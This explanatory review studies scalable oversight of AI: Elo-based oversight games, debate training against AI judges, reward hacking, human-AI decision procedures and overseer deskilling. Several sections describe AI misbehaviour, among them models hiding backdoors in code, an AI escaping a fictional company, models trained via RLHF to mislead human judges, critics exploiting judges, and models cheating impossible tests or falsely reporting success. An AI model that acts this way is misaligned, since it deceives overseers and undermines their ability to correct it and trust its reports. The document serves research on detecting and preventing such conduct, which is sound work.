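| Given a good split into easy parts | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Has to find the split, easy parts | 57% | 88% | 31 points |
| Given a good split into hard parts | 35% | 74% | 39 points |

When a question has already been split well into easy parts, the novice is almost as reliable as the expert, because the expert's advantage was in finding the split. If the overseers have to find the split themselves, the novice hardly improves and the gap widens. If the parts are still hard, both overseers do worse than if they had judged the whole question, and the novice's reliability drops far more than the expert's.

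## When the overseen model grows stronger or is trained against the judge

AI developers reward models for earning an overseer's approval, and they keep replacing them with more capable ones. An overseer who does well with today's model may therefore do worse later, and the decline may differ between weak and strong overseers. Office computers were not trained to persuade their users, so an accountant who could spot a certain kind of spreadsheet mistake one year could still spot it the next.

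### Success as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds as the overseen AI pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and had up to 14 language models play both roles in four games:

- In Debate, the overseer is the judge and the opponents are the debaters.
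- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides harmful behaviour in a program and the overseer inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while another AI tries to stop it.

Each model received one Elo score as an overseer and another as an opponent. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win. If the overseer's score is *E*ⱼ and the opponent's is *E*ₐ, then:

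chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₐ − *E*ⱼ)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability. They expected an overseer's score to stay flat until the model could play the game at all, then rise steadily, then level off once there was nothing left to learn. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. Their forecasts for the four oversight games assume that scores keep rising.

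In the rising stage, 100 extra points multiply the overseer's odds of success by about 1.78. This raises a 10% chance to 16%, a 50% chance to 64% and an 80% chance to 88%. In the flat stages, extra ability makes no difference. A very weak overseer might therefore have to improve a lot before its verdicts get better.

Debate gave the most encouraging results. On the TruthfulQA question set, more able judges raised the success rate and more able debaters did not lower it, perhaps because improvements in both debaters cancel out. Engels and colleagues saw similar trends on two other question sets, but on a fourth, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ability made much difference.

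The opposite happened in Backdoor Code, where general ability helped opponents more than overseers. However, the more able opponents succeeded mainly because more of their hidden changes worked, and overseers found the working ones no harder to detect.

The table shows the estimated success rates when the overseen AI is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
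| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, although in debate it cannot fall much below 50%.

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and both players' scores rise point for point with general ability.

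| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 800 points | 9% | 33% (four steps) |

With a chain, starting from an overseer 400 points more able raises the chance of success from 33% to 58%. The chain helps only because the game favours the overseer. Without that advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps would lower the chance from 9% to 6%.

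The reported rates are rough. The models tested spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The ability scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, so they may partly reflect how much people like a model's style. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive the overseer rather than training them to, so the results cover an overseen AI that is more able but not one that has learned from the overseer's verdicts.

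### Which mistakes survive training

Training on an overseer's verdicts removes the mistakes the overseer catches and keeps the ones the overseer misses. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain plain mistakes and 10% contain subtle ones. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the overseer approves it.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
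| Approves right answers | 90% | 90% |
| Approves plain mistakes | 30% | 10% |
| Approves subtle mistakes | 90% | 50% |
| Catch rate before training | 55% | 80% |
| Catch rate after three rounds | 16% | 51% |
| Wrong answers before training | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers after three rounds | 16% | 3% |

Both models improve, but both overseers catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. The novice's catch rate falls further because the novice cannot tell subtle mistakes from right answers, so training never makes subtle mistakes rarer relative to right answers. The expert approves subtle mistakes less often than right answers, so training keeps removing them. After three rounds, each overseer approves about 89% of answers, so the approval rates don't show that the novice's model makes more than five times as many mistakes as the expert's.

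The outcome is worse if the novice slightly prefers subtle mistakes, for example because they sound more confident. If the novice approves 95% of them, the share of right answers rises to 82% after four rounds, then falls to 29% after fifty, while the approval rate rises throughout. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in how its work is judged.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training can have this effect on human judges. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automated stand-ins for human approval to provide the rewards. For the questions, the stand-ins were models trained on people's ratings of either similar answers or general chatbot conversations. For the programs, the stand-in was two simple tests like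 those people wrote when checking code.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program. The catch rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
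|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' work. People caught fewer mistakes even though they spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness does not explain the drop. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward, rather than training in general, therefore seem to be why people missed more mistakes.

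### Training with an opponent

An opponent that points out a model's mistakes might make it harder for the model to learn to exploit a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging its answers. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

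In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, it also saw a critique by the same model, acting as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. A third version rewarded correct answers directly. In the other two, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

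| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Its more useful effect was to keep accuracy from falling for much longer. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training.

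The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. However, a word limit can leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake.

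In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that an unfair critic may be tolerable because only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic can exaggerate as long as the solver learns to give better answers. They still regard the critic's behaviour as one of the method's main drawbacks.

A parallel experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, had more mixed results. The solver became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with unfounded criticism. The solver had almost mastered the problems before training, so Wells and others limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

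A protocol that works for training may be a poor one for accepting or rejecting finished work, because a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose an aggressive critic lowers the judge's approval rate from 80% to 20% for right answers and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right answers, so its verdicts are a poor way to decide which work to accept. But a right answer used to be twice as likely as a wrong one to be approved and is now four times as likely, so training still favours right answers.

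Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training too. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by having a model write many answers and keeping those that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, this selection raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

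The two results could both be right. Selection can only choose among answers a model already produces, while training can teach it new ways to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiments and notes that stronger pressure on the solver might make a trained critic worthwhile.

Giving the judge smaller pieces to check did not protect it. Kenton and colleagues asked the solver to write its work in short numbered steps, which should have made each one easier to verify. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. The result is a reason for caution about methods that split up questions, although here the solver chose the steps and no independent assistant answered them.

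A critic that can classify solutions correctly may also struggle to convince the judge. When the researchers rewarded a critic for correct classifications, it learned to make them reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. In the debates without training, judges gained when the critic classified solutions better than they did. The newer result suggests that this advantage may not be enough if the judge is unreliable or slow to change its verdict.

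*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, an unreliable judge can make what the AI learns less accurate than the judge's own errors would suggest. The paper also finds that cooperating AIs can sometimes teach a learner better than competing ones.

### Mistakes in automated research

Unlike mathematics, much of the research that developers hope to automate has no answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at UK AISI, argues that AI agents studying whether the next AI system is safe could produce a convincing but wrong assessment, even if none of them intends to deceive anyone. Training the agents on human approval would leave the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, use arguments that people cannot follow, and produce so much work that reviewers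 have to hurry.

Reviewers could overestimate an AI's safety even if every paper were sound, by treating papers that share an assumption as independent. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a new AI is safe. If the odds start even and the papers are independent, the chance that the AI is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence in that case, the chance that the AI is unsafe is about 10%.

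Copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning, so their papers are likely to share more assumptions than papers by separate human teams. A reviewer who is excellent at checking individual papers could miss these shared assumptions as easily as a novice. Reviewers would need to notice what the papers have in common, and a test that presents one answer at a time would not measure that skill.

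In most fields, later results eventually expose such mistakes. With a safety assessment, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the problem.

This is an argument about future research, not a measurement. The paper does cite signs that current models misreport their work. When developers gave them impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily. The drop in catch rates that Wen and colleagues found is more direct evidence that training makes mistakes harder to find, but it comes from small models and short tasks.

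### Whether weaker judges lose more

The most direct evidence comes from a further experiment in which Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, although the reply had not helped with the normal judge. With both, the solver trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic.

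In this case, the weaker judge was more vulnerable and also gained more from extra help. Both judges were the same model with the same knowledge, so the experiment resembles comparing a hurried reviewer with a careful one. It does not show whether a judge who lacks knowledge would gain as much. The help was imperfect, since the critic often persuaded the weakened judge with false claims.

Judges that look equally good on a fixed test can differ greatly once a model trains against them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small AI judges to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. Afterward, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the larger judge on a fixed set of answers.

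The difference between judges that reasoned and judges that answered immediately was much larger when the researchers used them to train other models. Models trained with the judges that answered immediately earned rising rewards from those judges but falling scores from the larger judge. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a model that the larger judge scored highly, while training with a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason led to severe reward hacking.

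However, Liu and colleagues found that the high scores came from answers that deceived the larger judge too. These answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the default judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. GPT-4.1 preferred them to answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A stronger judge used after training may therefore miss the same faults as the weaker judge that supplied the rewards.

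Nobody has run the equivalent comparison with people. Wen and colleagues say they did not study evaluators of differing ability. Their programming judges had the highest catch rate at the start, and it fell by the fewest points, but these judges worked on a different task with a different model, so skill may not be the reason. A direct test would train one model on novices' verdicts and another on experts', then measure how many of each model's mistakes each group catches.

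Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will expose flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the process prevents it. If they are right, a more skilled judge would delay the fall in accuracy during training but not prevent it.

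## Choosing and testing assisted overseers

Developers still have to choose judges, even if strong enough training would eventually expose the flaws in any of them. They can compare candidates by how much effort each one needs to catch a mistake.

### Many novices or a few experts

Suppose 15% of an AI's answers are wrong, and the assisted novice and expert from the earlier example catch 14% and 48% of these mistakes. If a novice's review costs 1 unit and an expert's costs 4, each caught mistake costs about 48 units with the novice (1/(0.15 × 0.14)) and about 56 with the expert (4/(0.15 × 0.48)).

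Novices are cheaper per catch but miss 86% of the mistakes. In 1,000 answers containing 150 mistakes, novices catch 21 for 1,000 units, or about 48 each, while experts catch 72 for 4,000. The 51 extra catches cost 3,000 units, or about 59 each. If a missed mistake does less than 48 units of harm, neither kind of review is worth its cost. Novices are the better value when the harm is between 48 and 59 units, and experts are when it is higher. These figures ignore the right answers that reviewers wrongly reject, about 2% for novices and 4% for experts.

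A developer could instead hire four novices for the price of one expert. If the novices made independent mistakes and a single rejection blocked an answer, they would catch 45% of the AI's mistakes (1 − 0.86⁴), almost as many as the expert. They would also reject about 9% of right answers. But if all four missed the same mistakes, they would catch only 14%. Majority voting would catch fewer mistakes, because most novices miss any given mistake. A majority of three independent novices would catch about 5%.

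The expert costs less per catch only if an expert review costs less than about 3.4 times as much as a novice review. Pay can differ by far more than that. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, lists rates from $15 an hour for entry-level annotators to more than $500 for experts. If an expert review cost 33 times as much as a novice review, each extra catch would cost over 600 units. If experts work faster than novices, the difference in cost per review would be smaller than the difference in hourly pay.

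### Whom AI developers are hiring

Recent reporting suggests that developers now buy much more specialist feedback than before. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), earlier chatbots relied on thousands of workers who wrote example replies and scored the chatbot's answers. Chatbots trained on these scores became good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars to professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor, a company that supplies these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

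The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI models to do their jobs. The workers in bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) include corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people who recently finished advanced degrees.

These reports show a growing market for specialists, but not that general crowd work is shrinking. One former journalist in the 凤凰网 feature wrote criteria for Mercor, then took another job there scoring ordinary conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The reports also don't compare the accuracy of specialists and crowd workers, and the companies that supply specialists benefit from advertising those specialists' credentials.

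An expert who writes a good checklist can improve every verdict that relies on it, whereas scoring an answer affects only one verdict. This resembles amplification with a split that an expert has already found, which is where novices came closest to experts. It has the same weakness, because a checklist that omits something important will mislead everyone who uses it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

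In the example, the novice would catch 55% of the AI's mistakes without seeing its verdict, but would also reject 45% of its right answers. A second person could judge which rejections were correct. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with a majority vote of three people on six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. An AI can be a more useful second voter than another person because people's mistakes tend to resemble each other's more than the AI's. But the tree beats both the AI alone and the human majority only when people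 and the AI are about equally accurate and their mistakes don't overlap too much, so it offers less when the AI is much better than the people.

In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 points on average.

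For five of the datasets, they also divided people into three groups by unaided accuracy. The table shows how much more accurate the tree was than AI advice at each skill level of the first person and the tie-breaker.

| First person | Any tie-breaker | Low-performing tie-breaker | High-performing tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | +8.0 points | −1.0 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | +3.2 points | −3.3 | +9.7 |
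| High performer | +1.9 points | −2.9 | +5.6 |

Low performers gained most, largely because the tie-breaker was often more skilled than they were. Some of the difference may be luck, since the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they used in the tree. The more practical finding is that the tie-breaker's skill matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues recommend saving the best people for this role, because a tie-breaker is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

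The tree was more accurate because people often didn't take good advice. When the AI was right and the person disagreed, people who received advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was therefore about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

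This is a serious drawback if the aim is to catch mistakes. The tree overturns a wrong AI verdict only if both people get the case right. Suppose the first judge in the example is the unaided novice (55% accurate) and the tie-breaker is the unaided expert (80%). If all mistakes are independent, they catch 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% of the AI's mistakes, and the expert has to review 46.5% of the answers.

| | Assisted novice | Assisted expert | Tree with novice, then expert |
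|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Catch rate | 14% | 48% | 44% |
| Cost per caught mistake | 48 | 56 | 43 |
| Right answers rejected | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 89% | 84% |

Here the tree catches nearly as many mistakes as the assisted expert for about 70% of the cost, but it rejects more good work. The result would be worse if people tended to miss the same mistakes. The tie-breaker should also judge without knowing which answer came from the AI, or the tie-breaker could defer to the AI too.

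### Routing by confidence

Another way to save expert time is to accept the AI's verdict when it is confident and send only the uncertain cases to people. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues ran the AI fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same rating. People judged the 280 of the 1,918 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower.

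| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human majority vote on everything | 80.6% |
| AI on everything | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with assisted people on uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The assisted people saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. Of several kinds of help tested on the uncertain sentences, only this one significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

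The benefit then disappeared as people became more skilled. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. The rounds did not necessarily include the same individuals, but this is unusually direct evidence that assistance can stop helping as overseers improve. Practice may also explain part of the two-point gain in the table, because participants in the assisted round could have taken part in earlier ones.

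Routing makes experts more affordable. At 4 units per review, experts could judge the 280 uncertain sentences for 1,120 units, while novices would cost 1,918 units to judge every sentence once. However, no human checked more than half of the AI's mistakes, because the AI was confident about them. It was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw.

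Other studies found less benefit from routing or from adding help to it. Xu and colleagues found that routing was only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone on their eight sets of questions. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of whether people would do better than the AI, so the best routing rules kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also studied fact-checking and concluded that AI should handle the cases where it is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. People gave the prediction too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and they made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

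### Experts who only rule things out

Routing only works if someone can judge the hard cases. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes how to measure an AI's accuracy from partial judgements, where each specialist can only rule out answers in their own field.

Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researcher picks one of these specialists at random and asks whether the answer in their field is right. If the specialist says no, the researcher records whether the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. If *q* is the share of these cases in which the AI avoided it, then:

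estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, an AI that is wrong 15% of the time will pick the ruled-out option in a third of its errors, or 5% of the time overall. So *q* is 95%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

A "not this one" label carries less information than a full answer. It takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of these labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.4 labels in this example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the AI is right 20% of the time. Specialists' mistakes also matter more as the number of options grows. An error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimate by 3 points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

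The researchers tested the method on questions with known answers, using the answers to simulate what specialists would say. When they combined the simulated labels with some ordinary ones, their estimates were close to the AI's true accuracy on most datasets. They also used the labels to guide an automated search for AI workflows, and the workflows it found outperformed ones designed by hand. No real specialists took part, so the study doesn't show how often specialists would be wrong or unsure. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a research plan or an essay doesn't have.

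To check a single answer, it would be simpler to ask the specialist whose field covers the option the AI chose. If that specialist is reliable, their verdict settles whether the AI is right. Random selection, however, lets researchers reuse the same labels to score other AIs. In either case, specialists should judge without knowing what the AI chose, so that they cannot defer to it.

### Designing a test

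To find out whether help does more for weaker overseers, a researcher needs four groups: novices alone, novices with help, experts alone and experts with help. The researcher then subtracts the experts' gain from the novices' gain. Researchers should identify novices by their credentials or by their scores on questions that aren't used to measure the gain, because otherwise regression to the mean will make novices appear to gain more.

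This design needs a lot of data, because the random errors in all four cells add up. If accuracy is about *p* in each cell and the researcher wants to detect a difference in gains of *d*, the number of judgements needed per cell is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* = 60% and *d* = 10 points, the formula gives about 750 judgements per cell, or 3,000 in total. Detecting an effect of the same size between one assisted group and one unassisted group takes about 750 judgements in total.

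| What the test has to detect | Judgements per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point gain in one group of overseers | 375 | 750 |
| A 10-point difference between two gains | 750 | 3,000 |
| The same difference in catch rates, if 15% of answers are wrong | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| The same difference in catch rates, if 1% of answers are wrong | 75,000 | 300,000 |

The last two rows are much larger because catch rates can be measured only from judgements of wrong answers. Both rows are rough, since they assume the same 60% baseline. Smaller differences need far more data, because halving *d* quadruples the number of judgements required. In Chen and colleagues' study, tutors' and novices' gains differed by about 2 points, and detecting that difference reliably would have taken about 15,000 judgements per cell. Xu and colleagues calculated that their study had only 5.4% power to detect the 0.4-point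 benefit from routing.

These numbers also assume that every judgement is independent, but one person's judgements tend to be alike. Suppose each person judges 30 answers, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.05. The researcher then needs 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many judgements, or about 61 people per cell. Having the same people judge some answers with help and others without it reduces the number of extra judgements needed, because differences in their general ability cancel out.

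Researchers should report results separately for answers the AI got right and answers it got wrong, because an overall gain can hide a fall in the catch rate, as it did for both overseers in the earlier example.

Adding wrong answers reduces the number of judgements a test needs. If half of the answers are wrong, 1,500 judgements per cell are enough to compare catch rates. However, people who see many mistakes may look harder for them than they would at work. UK AISI notes that real auditors may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and lists this as a problem for further research. A developer could use a test with many mistakes to choose overseers, then plant a few known mistakes in their normal work to see whether they stay alert. The planted mistakes need to be as subtle as the ones that remain after training, or the overseers will seem better than they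 are.

### Whether overseers keep their skill

An overseer who always works with help may gradually lose the ability to judge without it. The best-known evidence is Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, these doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and 22.4% afterwards.

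The study compared two three-month periods and did not randomise who used the AI, so differences in patients or season might explain the change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors by experience. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

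| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is some reassurance about deskilling, but the trial was too small to rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed at most 25 procedures each in the last phase.

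Experiments outside medicine more often find short-term harm from using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems with or without AI. When the researchers removed the AI for the last three problems, people who had been using it solved fewer of them and skipped more than people who had never had it. Some of this difference may be spurious, because people who couldn't do fractions could have stayed in the study with the AI's help, while similar people in the other group dropped out.

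*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The people who asked may already have been weaker. Their results with the AI also overestimated how well they did later, so an employer cannot judge unaided skill from assisted work.

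How people use AI seems to affect how well they later work without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes a school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encourages people to reflect on their own thinking while they use an assistant. People who received this feedback left fewer answers to the assistant and later did about as well without AI as people who had never used it, but no better.

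Checking claims is closer to an overseer's work. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people judged claims more accurately with AI, but when they judged new claims without it just afterwards, their accuracy declined from week to week. No group worked without AI throughout, so tiredness or harder claims might explain the decline.

Trattner proposes a test that could settle the matter. One group would practise with an AI that gives its verdict first, and a second with an AI that shows evidence and asks for their judgement before giving its own. A third group would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI groups with the group that practised without it is especially important for novices, because AI may replace the practice that would have made them experts.

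Until someone runs such a test on overseers of different skill, a developer can have overseers judge a random share of their normal work before seeing any AI verdict. This keeps them in practice, and comparing those judgements with later audits would show whether their unaided skill is declining.
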